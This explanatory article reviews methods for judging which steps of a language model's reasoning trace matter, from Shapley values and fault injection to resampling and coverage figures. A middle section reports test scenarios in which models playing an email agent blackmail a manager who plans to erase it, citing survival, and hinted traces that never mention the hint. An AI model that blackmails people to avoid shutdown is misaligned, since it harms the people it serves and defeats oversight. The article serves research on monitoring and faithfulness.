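The Shapley value, from game theory, is a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of the original answer when only the steps in the set *S* are intact. Starting with every step corrupted, the experimenter restores the steps one at a time and records how much each one raises *v*. A step's Shapley value is the average amount it raises *v* over all possible orders of restoration.

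The pens trace has two such orders. If the calculation comes first, it raises the probability of 30 from 0 to 1, and the check then adds nothing. If the check comes first, it gets the whole increase and the calculation adds nothing. Each step's value is therefore

(1 + 0) / 2 = 1/2.

With three interchangeable steps, each would get a third of the credit. The values always add up to the difference between the intact trace and the fully corrupted one, so redundancy can't make the total disappear.

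However, two steps that are both needed also get a half each, because whichever comes second completes the answer. Therefore, the Shapley value alone can't distinguish substitutes from steps that work only together. Injecting a fault into one step at a time can, since the effect is 0 for each substitute and 1 for each needed step.

The larger problem is the amount of computation. Exact values require *v* for every set of intact steps, and *n* steps have 2^*n* sets. Ten steps have 1,024 sets, twenty have about a million, and 144 have about 2.2 × 10⁴³. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by treating each mathematical expression as one component and sampling the sets that contain it. An experimenter could also sample the orders. With 144 steps, 100 random orders would take 14,400 sets, or 1.44 million continuations at 100 per set. Corrupting each step separately takes a hundredth as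 many continuations.

Evidence that the extra computation is worthwhile comes mainly from related problems. *SkillShapley* (2026) computes exact values for blocks of written instructions given to AI agents. Deleting the blocks with the highest values lowered performance faster than deleting those chosen by simpler methods. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example with three cooperating agents. They receive 3, 11 and 0 points under its sampled reference values, but 0, 8 and 0 when scored by leaving out one agent at a time.

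The Shapley value ignores the order of the steps in a reasoning trace, although that order matters. It gives the same weight to restoring the check first as to restoring the calculation first, even though the model wrote the calculation before the check. Some of the sets also keep a conclusion but remove the steps that led to it, and the model would probably never have written such text.

### The True-Thinking Score

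Zhao and colleagues test each step in only two settings. In one, all the earlier steps are intact. In the other, all of them are corrupted. Write *q* for the question, *C* for the earlier steps, *C′* for their corrupted versions, *s* and *s′* for the original and corrupted versions of the tested step, and *y* for the model's answer after the full trace. The True-Thinking Score, or TTS, is

TTS(*s*) = ½ × ( |P(*y* | *q*, *C*, *s*) − P(*y* | *q*, *C*, *s′*)| + |P(*y* | *q*, *C′*, *s*) − P(*y* | *q*, *C′*, *s′*)| ).

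The first difference measures necessity and the second measures sufficiency. Because the differences are absolute values, a step can score high by pushing the model either towards or away from its final answer. To corrupt a step, Zhao and colleagues change its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, or delete the tested step if it has no numbers. They add a cue for the final result straight after the tested step and read the probability there, so the model's input never includes the later steps.

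For the pens trace, the scores are as follows:

- The calculation has no earlier steps, so the two settings are the same. The probability of 30 is 1 if the calculation is intact and 0 if it is corrupted. The score is ½ × (1 + 1) = 1.
- The check follows the calculation. If the calculation is intact, corrupting the check has no effect. If the calculation is corrupted, the check decides the answer. The score is ½ × (0 + 1) = ½.

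If the model had written the two steps in the opposite order, their scores would be reversed. The first step gets full credit because the model hasn't yet written its substitute when the experimenter reads the answer.

Order has the opposite effect when the model needs both steps. With only the first step, the model can't reach the answer whether that step is right or wrong, so the first step scores 0.

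| Relationship | Step | Effect of corrupting it alone | Shapley value | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either step is enough | First | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Either step is enough | Second | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Both steps are needed | First | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Both steps are needed | Second | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The second step scores ½ in both cases, so a published score of ½ doesn't show whether the step was necessary or sufficient. Reporting the two differences separately would show which it was. Zhao and colleagues found that the two values often differ greatly for the same step, which is a good reason to measure both.

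With three or more steps, the score can also miss a step that has a substitute. Suppose the first line gives the cost of the pens, the second gives the bill as 30, and the third gives a discount of 6. The model can get 30 from the second line alone, or from the first and third together. Corrupting the third line has no effect while the second is intact, and keeping it intact doesn't help when the first two are corrupted. The third line therefore scores 0, although it would decide the answer if only the second were wrong. Its Shapley value is 1/6, because it completes the answer in one of the six orders in which the lines can be added. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their score may not capture every causal pathway.

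#### What the scores show

Most steps score close to 0 and a few score very high. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the mean step score on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of the steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% scored above 0.7.

Zhao and colleagues also counted the steps that scored 0.005 or less, meaning that corrupting them changed the answer's probability by at most half a percentage point on average. On competition problems from the MATH benchmark, these made up nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. The three models write traces of different lengths, which can affect these percentages.

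Zhao and colleagues call these steps decorative, but some may score low only because of when the answer is read. Scalena and colleagues found that a model's forced answer often settles in a single step. Before that point, the original answer may be improbable whether the tested step is right or wrong. After it, an intact context already supplies the answer, so a step can score only on sufficiency. Many steps would therefore probably score low even if the model had used most of its early steps to reach that point. This could also explain why later steps scored higher on average.

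The scores are better evidence about checks, because a check comes after the calculation it could replace. In one example from Nemotron3-Nano, corrupting a check changed the answer's probability by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether the earlier steps were intact or corrupted. Zhao and colleagues report that about 12% of the checking steps from one model and 21% from another scored below 0.005. So some checks don't provide a second way to reach the answer, although most checks in those two models had a larger effect.

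#### Removing many steps at once

Pruning, which deletes steps from a finished trace, gives some evidence about redundancy because it removes many steps together. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps of Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces by score and had the model answer again from the shortened text. Removing the lowest-scoring half largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. If the low-scoring steps had been substitutes only for one another, removing them all should have lowered accuracy more. But the remaining text may still have contained other substitutes, or a line stating the answer that the model could copy.

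They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own traces, each with half its steps removed. The abstract says this shortened the model's reasoning by 66%, but the table of results doesn't support that figure. On MATH, the average trace fell from 732 tokens to 488, and

(732 − 488) / 732 = 33%.

The training worked well, but it shortened the reasoning on MATH by about a third. The claimed 66% is close to the share of tokens that remained. On GSM8K, the training shortened the reasoning by 20%, from 349 tokens to 279. Accuracy stayed at 88% on MATH and rose from 76% to 87% on GSM8K. A competing method, which trained the model on concise traces the model had written from examples, shortened MATH traces to 496 tokens but lowered accuracy to 79%.

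### A linear model of the whole trace

A step can influence later steps as well as the answer. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) presents AttriCoT, a method that estimates the effect of each part of the question and trace on every later part.

AttriCoT splits the question into *S* units and the model's output, including the answer, into *T* units. For each output unit *t*, it models the average log probability of the unit's original words as

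*γₜ* + Σ *αₛₜxₛ* + Σ *βᵣₜyᵣ* + error.

*xₛ* is 1 if unit *s* of the question is present and 0 if removed, and *yᵣ* is defined the same way for each output unit *r* before *t*. The coefficients *α* and *β* are the importance scores, and *γₜ* is the value when nothing comes before unit *t*. This is a structural causal model, a set of equations that predict what happens to each part when an experimenter intervenes on the others.

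To estimate the coefficients, AttriCoT removes each unit in turn and runs the model once over the remaining text. This run, called a forward pass, gives the probability of every later unit without generating new text. The method needs *S* + *T* forward passes, plus one for the original text if its probabilities aren't already available. For a question of 6 sentences and an output of 144, that is at most 151 forward passes, whereas testing each output sentence 100 times would take 14,400 continuations. But the later text stays in place, so the final answer may seem to depend mostly on whichever line the model can copy it from.

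The equations add up separate effects and have no term for two units acting together. In the pens example, using probabilities of 0 and 1 instead of log probabilities for simplicity, removing either step alone leaves the probability of answering 30 at 1. The fitted coefficients are therefore both 0, and the equation wrongly predicts that the model will still answer 30 with both steps removed. If a run with both steps removed is added to the data, the best linear fit to all four combinations gives each step a coefficient of ½, the same as its Shapley value, but every prediction is still off by a quarter.

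Wei and colleagues tried something similar. Their extended version doubles the number of passes, and each extra pass removes a randomly chosen pair of units. They measured quality by how far the probability of a unit fell when they removed the earlier units that the method had ranked highest. On GSM8K, the extended version improved this measure by less than 1% for all four models.

Such a small gain doesn't show that redundancy is rare. With 150 units there are 11,175 pairs, so 150 randomly drawn pairs have only about a 1.3% chance of including any particular one. Wei and colleagues list the linear equations and the reliance on removing single units as limitations.

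Wei and colleagues also found that the question's weight was high for the first steps of the output, then fell, and rose again to a peak between about 50 and 80% of the way through. They think the later rise may come from models checking their answers against the question. Such checks could replace an earlier calculation, as the check does in the pens trace, so these later steps may be a good place to look for substitutes.

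### One fault or several?

Engineers usually inject faults by flipping one bit per run, although a single particle can corrupt several. Sangchoolie, Pattabiraman and Karlsson tested this simplification in *One Bit is (Not) Enough*, with 27 million experiments on 15 programs. They flipped up to 30 bits in a run, either in the same register or up to 1,000 instructions apart, and counted silent data corruptions, in which a program finishes normally but its output is wrong.

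Single flips produced a higher share of silent corruptions than multiple flips in 92% of the experiment sets. *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Single and Multiple Bit-Flip Errors* (2020), a later version of the same study, adds that multiple flips raised the share by more than 5 percentage points in only about 2% of sets. Most of those sets reached their highest share with three flips or fewer. Extra flips likely add few silent corruptions because they make a program more likely to crash, and a crash is not silent.

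These results support using single faults to estimate how often a randomly placed hardware fault will corrupt the output, but they give much weaker support for using single faults to decide which steps of a trace matter. A model given a damaged trace will normally still answer, so extra faults don't turn wrong answers into crashes. An average over random faults can also miss a pair of steps that can stand in for each other. A trace of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs, and if only one is such a pair, a random double fault will almost never hit it.

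Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4 recovered less often when the same wrong number appeared twice in a trace than when it appeared once. This is only a partial test of redundancy, because the second mention didn't replace a correct one in the earlier text, but it shows that the effect of a fault depends on what the other steps contain.

The single-fault assumption is therefore reasonable for studying what happens after a model makes one mistake, particularly if the model then writes the rest of the trace itself. In that design, the experimenter deletes the later steps, so a later check can protect the answer only if the model writes it again. But an earlier step that can stand in for the altered one remains in the trace and can still hide the fault's effect.

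Testing every pair in the 144-sentence trace with 100 runs each would take more than a million runs. A more practical test is to corrupt all the sentences that state the same value at once, using the same wrong number in each, and to corrupt an equal number of unrelated sentences as a control. If two faults each change the answer in 10% of runs and act independently, together they should change it in 1 − 0.9² = 19%. A rate of 60% would suggest that when only one step was corrupted, the model could often use the other instead.

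## Should the altered step be written by hand or sampled from the model?

A short program can change "12 x 3 = 36" to "12 x 3 = 46", but a model that can multiply would rarely write the second line itself. If the model's final answer doesn't change, that may be because it doesn't use that step or because the line looks out of place. Some researchers therefore have the model write the replacement. This makes the altered text more natural but gives the experimenter less control over its content.

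### Why engineers want realistic faults

Engineers who inject bugs into software have the same problem. Flipping a bit imitates the effect of radiation on memory well, but bugs come from human mistakes, which are much harder to imitate. Natella (2011), in *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection*, studied a technique that inserts the kinds of bug most common in widely used software. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems, up to 72% of the inserted bugs were unrealistic because the test cases consistently caught them, so developers would have removed them before release.

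These bugs were of realistic kinds, but they were put in places where such bugs are unrealistic. Giving 46 as the product of 12 and 3 has a similar flaw, since models sometimes get products wrong, but rarely one this easy.

Realism matters most when the aim is to measure something. Natella defines coverage as

c = Σ h(f, a) × p(f, a),

where h is 1 if the system handles fault f under activation a and 0 if it doesn't, and p is the relative probability of that combination in real use. Suppose a model recovers from 90% of absurd numbers and 10% of plausible slips. A test with equal numbers of each gives a recovery rate of 50%. If 95% of the errors in real traces are plausible slips, the true rate is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 10% = 14%.

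An experimenter who is only looking for weaknesses can use less realistic faults. Natella, Winter and colleagues (2018) point out in *Analyzing the Effects of Bugs on Software Interfaces* that crude faults such as flipped bits have exposed weaknesses in fragile systems. But when the researchers inserted more than 10,000 bugs into the components of ten programs, the resulting errors seldom looked like flipped bits, and most of the wrong values were close to the right ones. Crude faults can therefore show that a system breaks, but not how often it will break in use. Natella also warns that even in a search for weaknesses, unrealistic faults can lead developers to spend effort on problems that never occur.

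The source of the faults can also change the kind of failure they cause. In *Beyond Fixed Fault Models*, De Rosa, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared handmade rules for inserting bugs with two language models they had trained on real bugs. They inserted the bugs into OpenStack, software that runs cloud services. In the 37 functions that all three methods altered, the rules caused an observable failure 19 times, and the models did so 18 and 22 times. But in the 20 of these functions that belong to OpenStack's computing service, the rules crashed the service only once, while the models crashed it six and five times. The rules caused more silent failures, in which an operation reports success but leaves something unusable (seven, against two and four). These counts are small, and the study didn't test which bugs were closest to real ones, but an experimenter who compares handwritten and sampled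 faults in a trace should look at the kinds of outcome as well as the share of changed answers.

### Replacing a sentence with one the model might have written

*Thought Anchors* uses resampling to estimate how much it mattered that the model wrote a particular sentence and not something else it could have written at the same point. For each sentence, the researchers did the following:

1. They cut the trace just before the sentence and had the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each run starts with a replacement that the model wrote itself.
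2. They cut the trace just after the sentence and again ran it 100 times, so that all these runs contain the original.
3. They discarded the runs from step 1 in which the replacement meant the same as the original.
4. They compared the answers in the remaining runs with the answers from step 2.

The researchers compared meanings using a small separate model that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings should have embeddings that point in similar directions. The researchers counted a replacement as different if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's was below 0.8, the median for pairs of originals and replacements.

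They compared the answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a) / Q(a)],

where P(a) is the share of runs with a different sentence that end in answer *a*, and Q(a) is the share of runs with the original sentence that do. The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It doesn't show whether the sentence made the correct answer more or less likely.

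The third step can make a large difference. Suppose the model starts the pens question with "I'll work out the full price first", and 90% of runs that contain this sentence end in 30. Of 100 runs without it, 60 start with a sentence that means the same, and 90% of those also end in 30. The other 40 start differently, perhaps by wondering whether the discount applies to each pen, and only half of them end in 30. Treating every other answer as a single category, the divergence is

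0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

If the experimenter had kept all 100 runs, the 60 near-copies would have hidden most of the effect, with 74% of runs ending in 30 and a divergence of only 0.10.

#### Plans and changes of course

The researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ten problems from the MATH benchmark. They chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each, for a total of 20 traces. They left out sentences that came after the point where over 98% of reruns gave the same answer.

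A language model sorted the sentences into eight kinds. About a third were calculations, the most common kind. But the sentences with the highest average importance were plans and expressions of uncertainty, including backtracking such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier". When the researchers instead forced an answer after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect.

The two results are compatible. Once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will nearly always carry out the conversion. Reruns from just after the plan include the calculation, so rerunning identifies the plan as the important step. A forced answer can't benefit from the plan until the calculation has been written, so forcing answers identifies the calculation instead.

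One of the problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 needs only three bits, but the model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. The share of correct reruns rose sharply at that sentence. Forcing the model to answer at that point didn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't yet done the conversion.

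A second model, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same difference between kinds of sentence. This supports the result, although the second model was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the researchers gave it the same ten problems.

A calculation that has low importance under resampling can still lead to a wrong answer when an experimenter corrupts it, because resampling doesn't test false results. When the model rewrote a calculation, the new sentence was usually much like the old one, so few runs were left to compare after the third step. The researchers warn that estimates are unreliable when fewer than about ten different replacements remain. Even those that remain may do another correct calculation first.

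#### Do attention patterns agree?

The researchers also compared their results with the behavior of the model's attention heads, the components that control how much each word draws on earlier words. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, focus strongly on a few earlier sentences. Plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks received the most attention from these heads. Sentences that received more attention also tended to have larger effects on later sentences in the reruns, but the rank correlation was only 0.22.

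In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for each later sentence. These changes correlated with the resampling results at 0.20 on average, and at 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 traces.

A rank correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. That agreement is too weak for attention to replace resampling, though the researchers reasonably consider the correlations substantial, because the methods measure partly different things and resampling adds noise. Attention from receiver heads also depends partly on a sentence's position in the trace, and blocking attention puts the model in a state it never encounters in normal use.

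Removing receiver heads gave some evidence that they matter for reasoning. The unaltered model's accuracy was 64%. With 512 of its 1,920 heads switched off, accuracy fell to 28% if they were the strongest receiver heads and to 37% if they were mostly other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the two scores were much closer, at 49% and 53%.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same attention score to a 7-billion-parameter model and reports that many of the highest-scoring sentences are plans or reflections. This supports the finding about attention but not the one about answers, because a high score only means that later sentences attend to that sentence.

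### On-policy and off-policy replacements

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, compares sampled sentences with handwritten ones. It calls a change on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise.

These terms describe how well a sentence fits its context, not who wrote it. A model's next words depend only on the text before them, so a sentence in a given place has the same effect whether a person or the model wrote it. Sampling from the model is a reliable way to find sentences that fit.

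Macar and colleagues used a scenario that Anthropic researchers designed to test whether models would misbehave under pressure. The model plays Alex, an AI system that handles email at a consulting firm. It learns from the messages that a manager named Kyle is having an affair and will erase it at 5 pm. Some models then blackmail him. In a related scenario, the model can expose someone's private information by whistleblowing.

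The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The sentences came from four sources:

- people, who wrote them for the purpose
- traces from other models
- other traces from the same model
- the model itself, which wrote many candidates at that exact point, from which the researchers kept those with the intended meaning

Sentences from the first three sources had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail or expose someone. Sentences the model had written at that point had much larger effects, and sometimes stopped the behaviour completely. The results were similar when the researchers inserted the sentences at random positions rather than at the most important ones.

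They also examined the 128 characters on either side of each insertion to see whether the model ignored the new sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or changed its plan. They repeated this on MATH problems. The table leaves out the acknowledgements, which make up the rest of each total.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | MATH: ignored | MATH: plan changed |
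|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored on-policy sentences less than half as often as the others, but it changed its plan only slightly more often in response to them. The larger difference in final behaviour must therefore have come mostly from how much the plan changed or from what happened later in the trace.

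On MATH problems, the model ignored handwritten sentences least often and on-policy ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. But the evidence is mixed, because on-policy sentences still had the largest average effect on a scale from 0 to 5 (3.84, compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones). None of the inserted sentences was a false result like "12 x 3 = 46", either. Their warning that off-policy edits understate a trace's effect is therefore well supported for decisions like blackmail, but much less so for calculations.

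It is also unclear why on-policy sentences worked better. The handwritten ones tended to be general, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this". One of the on-policy sentences was "However, that's speculative", which came just after the model's speculation that someone else might have Kyle's passcode. A sentence like this may work because it raises a relevant objection. Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent write sentences while seeing the probability the model assigned to each word. These still had less effect than the sampled ones, so high probability alone doesn't explain the difference.

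#### Does the model notice the edit?

Off-policy text may also fail because the model recognizes that it didn't write the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two options, such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text that argued for the other option, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. Afterwards they asked the model whether any of the earlier text was not its own.

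Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 9 to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and none of the unaltered text. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) warns that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected a change, but that tendency can't explain this result because it would have led Claude to flag unaltered text too. When the insertion was in its thinking, Claude also abandoned the inserted position 48.6% of the time, often without reporting that anything was wrong.

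A style mismatch mainly affected whether a model flagged the text, while a conflict with its own preference mainly affected whether it returned to its original answer. If the same is true of calculations, writing the 46 in the model's own style would make it harder to detect, but the model might still return to 30 because the 46, however it is worded, conflicts with what the model would have calculated.

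Handwritten edits can still have large effects. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) describes a robot control system that writes out its reasoning before acting. When the researchers swapped one item for another in the reasoning but left the instruction correct, the robot's success rate fell by 20.8 percentage points. When they made the swap in the instruction instead, inserting the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 points of the drop in success rate.

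### Removing an idea for good

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its content from the trace. If the model writes a remark about the discount instead of "12 x 3 = 36", it may still compute 36 two sentences later, which hides the effect of the replacement.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea again each time it returns:

1. Have the model rewrite the trace from the sentence onward.
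2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the original.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold, rewrite the trace from that sentence and search again.
4. Stop when no sentence is similar enough, or after a set number of rounds.

An idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives. If the 36 comes back twice and then stays away, its resilience is 2. High resilience means that the model keeps returning to the idea, but the answer need not depend on it, so the researchers measure importance separately. They use the same divergence as before, but only with runs in which nothing similar to the sentence appears from that point on.

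They applied both measures to the blackmail scenario, using four reasoning models, 20 traces ending in blackmail from each model, and 100 reruns per sentence. All kinds of sentence seemed about equally important under the ordinary measure, but plans stood out under the stricter one, such as a proposal to threaten Kyle with exposure. This is not very surprising, because a plan to send a threat is already close to the threat.

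#### Statements about survival

Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail, although they appear in many of the traces and seem to explain the behavior. They had the lowest resilience of any kind of sentence in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was also close to zero, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. A divergence of 0.003 means the total variation distance between the two sets of outcomes is at most √(0.003/2), or about 4 percentage points. Inserting extra statements about survival, on-policy or not, also barely changed the rate of blackmail.

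Macar and colleagues conclude that these statements look more like rationalizations than causes. They add that this is a null result and doesn't settle whether the models have some form of self-preservation. Even with the statements about survival removed, the instructions still tell the model to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the emails say it is about to be erased. The experiment shows that the model can blackmail Kyle without writing such a statement, but the threat of erasure could still be influencing it.

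### Moving part of a trace to another prompt

An influence can also be spread over so many sentences that changing one has little effect. To study this, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a trace that ended in the suggested answer but never mentioned the hint.

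They then copied the trace into a prompt with the same question and no hint, first using only its first sentence, then the first two, and so on. They had the model continue 100 times from each point. The model gave the suggested answer more often as it received more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it.

The hint therefore affects the answer at least partly through the text, and the model doesn't immediately reject the biased reasoning once the hint is removed. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many choices about what to recall, how to present it and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the traces with a hint.

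A further control would be to transplant traces from occasions when the model gives the same wrong answer without a hint. These would presumably make that answer more common too. If they produced the same gradual rise as the hinted traces, the rise would reflect how the model builds any argument for a wrong answer. Any difference would show what the hint had added.

Transplanted text is a more natural fault than a handwritten one, because the model produced it while making a real mistake.

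### When a handwritten fault is the better choice

The main advantage of writing a fault by hand is that the experimenter can predict the specific wrong answer it should cause, such as a bill of 40 from the 46. Sampled replacements can each lead to a different answer, so a changed answer shows that the choice of sentence mattered but not that the model used a particular value. Handwritten faults also allow a fair comparison between models, because each model can be given the same change.

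Handwritten steps also need much less computation. If a model wrote "12 x 3 = 46" once in 10,000 attempts, an experimenter would need about 10,000 samples to get the line once, and copying it into the trace would then have the same effect as typing it. There is no on-policy way to test the effect of a mistake that the model hardly ever makes.

Such a test can still be realistic, because not all the text in a trace comes from the model. Von Recum and colleagues mention noisy tool output and text planted by attackers as real sources of corruption. Suppose the model looks up the price of the pens and an outdated catalogue gives 5 pounds. The model would never have invented that price, but typing "5 pounds" by hand reproduces the fault accurately. The typed price should appear where the tool's output normally does, since a model may treat a tool's result differently from its own calculation.

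Resampling also works only if the model's answers vary. If the model answers 30 in nearly every run, whatever it writes first, almost every sentence will have an importance near zero. For this reason, the MATH experiment used problems that the model got right only some of the time, and its results may not hold for problems that the model nearly always gets right.

Because the similarity threshold is the median, about half of all replacements count as different in meaning, however alike they are. Embeddings are also poor at separating numbers. "12 x 3 = 36" and "12 x 3 = 46" differ by only one digit, so their similarity would probably be above the threshold, and the method would discard the 46 as a rewording. Experiments on calculations should compare the values directly.

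Resampling can take less computation when the question is about kinds of sentence. Macar and colleagues had a small model decide whether to interview job candidates, generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, and reran each trace only once from every sentence. They then grouped similar sentences and averaged the change in the share of candidates who got an interview. For one résumé, the reminder "But the question is whether to interview" raised this share by about 5 percentage points. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already determined the decision. These averages don't measure the effect of a particular sentence in a single trace.

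| Question | Suitable replacement |
|---|---|
| Does the model carry a wrong value through to its answer? | A handwritten fault that predicts a specific answer |
| Which sentence set the direction of the reasoning? | Sentences with a different meaning, sampled at the same point |
| Does the answer depend on an idea that the model keeps repeating? | Repeated resampling until the idea is gone |
| What happens when a tool or document is wrong? | A copy of a real or typical error, in the place where such text appears |
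| How often do the model's own mistakes change its answers? | Mistakes from the model's unaltered traces, in proportion to how often it makes them |

An experimenter can combine some of these methods. For the first question, the model could write the step in several ways, and a program could then change only the number in each version. The altered steps keep the model's style, and the predicted answer is still 40.

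To answer the last question, the experimenter collects traces in which the model made a mistake by itself, corrects the wrong step, and compares runs that continue from the corrected step with runs that continue from the mistake. This takes many traces if mistakes are rare, and someone has to find the wrong steps. But planted mistakes are a poor substitute, because the models that Phan and colleagues tested repaired far more of the planted mistakes than of their own.

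## What do coverage figures say about a trace?

Experimenters usually summarize the results of altering many steps as a percentage. Engineers use "coverage" for at least three different percentages, and papers on reasoning traces often report a fourth, the share of steps that are load-bearing. A single experiment can produce all four. Suppose an experimenter picks 20 steps at random from a 40-step trace, alters each in a separate run, and gets a wrong answer in 5 runs. A monitor then reads the 20 altered traces and spots the planted mistake in 12.

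| Figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage factor | 1 − 5/20 | 75% |
| Share of possible sites tested | 20/40 | 50% |
| Share of known faults caught | 12/20 | 60% |
| Estimated share of load-bearing steps | 5/20 | 25% |

The coverage factor, 1 − F/N for F failures in N injections, estimates how often the answer stays correct after a fault. Jia and Mu's error propagation rates for Gemma give coverage factors of 96.1% on GSM8K, 77.7% on MMLU and 59.1% on BBH. The 96.1% figure is discouraging for a monitor who hopes that the written steps determine the answer.

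The share of sites tested describes the experiment, not the system. In *FAIL*, Schirmeier, Hoffmann and colleagues call this share fault-injection coverage and define it by comparing the faults injected with the size of the whole fault space. Jia and Mu altered at most three positions per trace, which would be a quarter of the sites in a 12-step trace. A small share is fine if the experimenter chose the sites at random and tested enough of them.

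Fault coverage, the share of known faults that a test catches, comes from chip manufacturing. Engineers assume that any pin might be stuck at 0 or 1, and work out what fraction of these faults a set of test inputs would reveal. That fraction measures the quality of the test. With a reasoning trace, the test is whoever reads it, so coverage measures how well the reader detects mistakes. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes making four corrupted versions of each of 720 correct solutions, and keeping the original as a control, to see which corruptions an AI judge detects. A judge could catch every mistake planted in a trace even if the trace had no influence on the answer.

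The share of load-bearing steps equals 1 minus the coverage factor when altering each step either always or never changes the answer, but the two can differ when effects are partial. Suppose that altering any one of the 40 steps changes the answer in a quarter of runs. The coverage factor is still 75%, but the load-bearing share is 100% if the threshold is a 10-point effect and 0% if it is a 50-point effect. The choice of threshold also matters for real scores. In one model that Zhao and colleagues tested, nearly three times as many steps scored above 0.3 as above 0.7.

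### How four idle instructions improve coverage

Schirmeier and colleagues show with a tiny program that a percentage can improve when nothing has become safer. The program stores the letters "H" and "i" in memory, reads them back and sends them out. It takes 8 processor cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 8 × 16 = 128 points at which a bit could flip. Each letter occupies 8 bits and spends 3 cycles in memory before the program reads it, so 2 × 8 × 3 = 48 of the points cause a failure. The coverage factor is

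1 − 48/128 = 62.5%.

They then add four instructions at the start that do nothing. The program now takes 12 cycles and has 192 points, but the same 48 cause a failure:

1 − 48/192 = 75%.

Adding more idle instructions would bring coverage arbitrarily close to 100%. Schirmeier and colleagues jokingly call this method "Dilution Fault Tolerance". They list comparing programs by coverage percentage as the third and most important pitfall in interpreting fault injection.

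The same thing happened with a real protection method, which adds checksums and duplicate copies of important data. In the test program SYNC2, it raised coverage from 87.07% to 98.76%, but the number of points that cause a failure rose more than fivefold, from 85.5 million to 502 million. The protected version ran about 32 times as long and used nearly twice as much memory, so its fault space was about 61 times as large. Most of the new points were harmless, so coverage rose even though there were more harmful points.

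In another program, BIN_SEM2, the method raised coverage from 87.97% to 99.99% and cut the number of harmful points by a factor of about 1,600, while the running time hardly changed. Judged by coverage, the method looks successful in both programs, although it made the other program much worse.

### Which comparisons between traces does this affect?

If ten of a trace's 40 steps are load-bearing, its load-bearing share is 25%. If the model adds 40 idle remarks, such as "Let me think about this carefully", the answer still depends on the same ten steps, but the share falls to 12.5% and the coverage factor for a randomly chosen step rises from 75% to 87.5%.

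This problem can affect any comparison of shares between models that write traces of different lengths. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* compares 16 models by the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. It also gives the average number of steps per trace for six of them, and multiplying the two gives an estimate of how many necessary steps a trace contains. The table shows these estimates for GSM8K.

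| Model | Steps per trace | Share necessary | Necessary steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 11.8 | 28.4% | 3.35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.1 | 10.9% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8 | 8.8% | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.8 | 4.8% | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.0 | 3.6% | 0.25 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5 | 1.4% | 0.08 |

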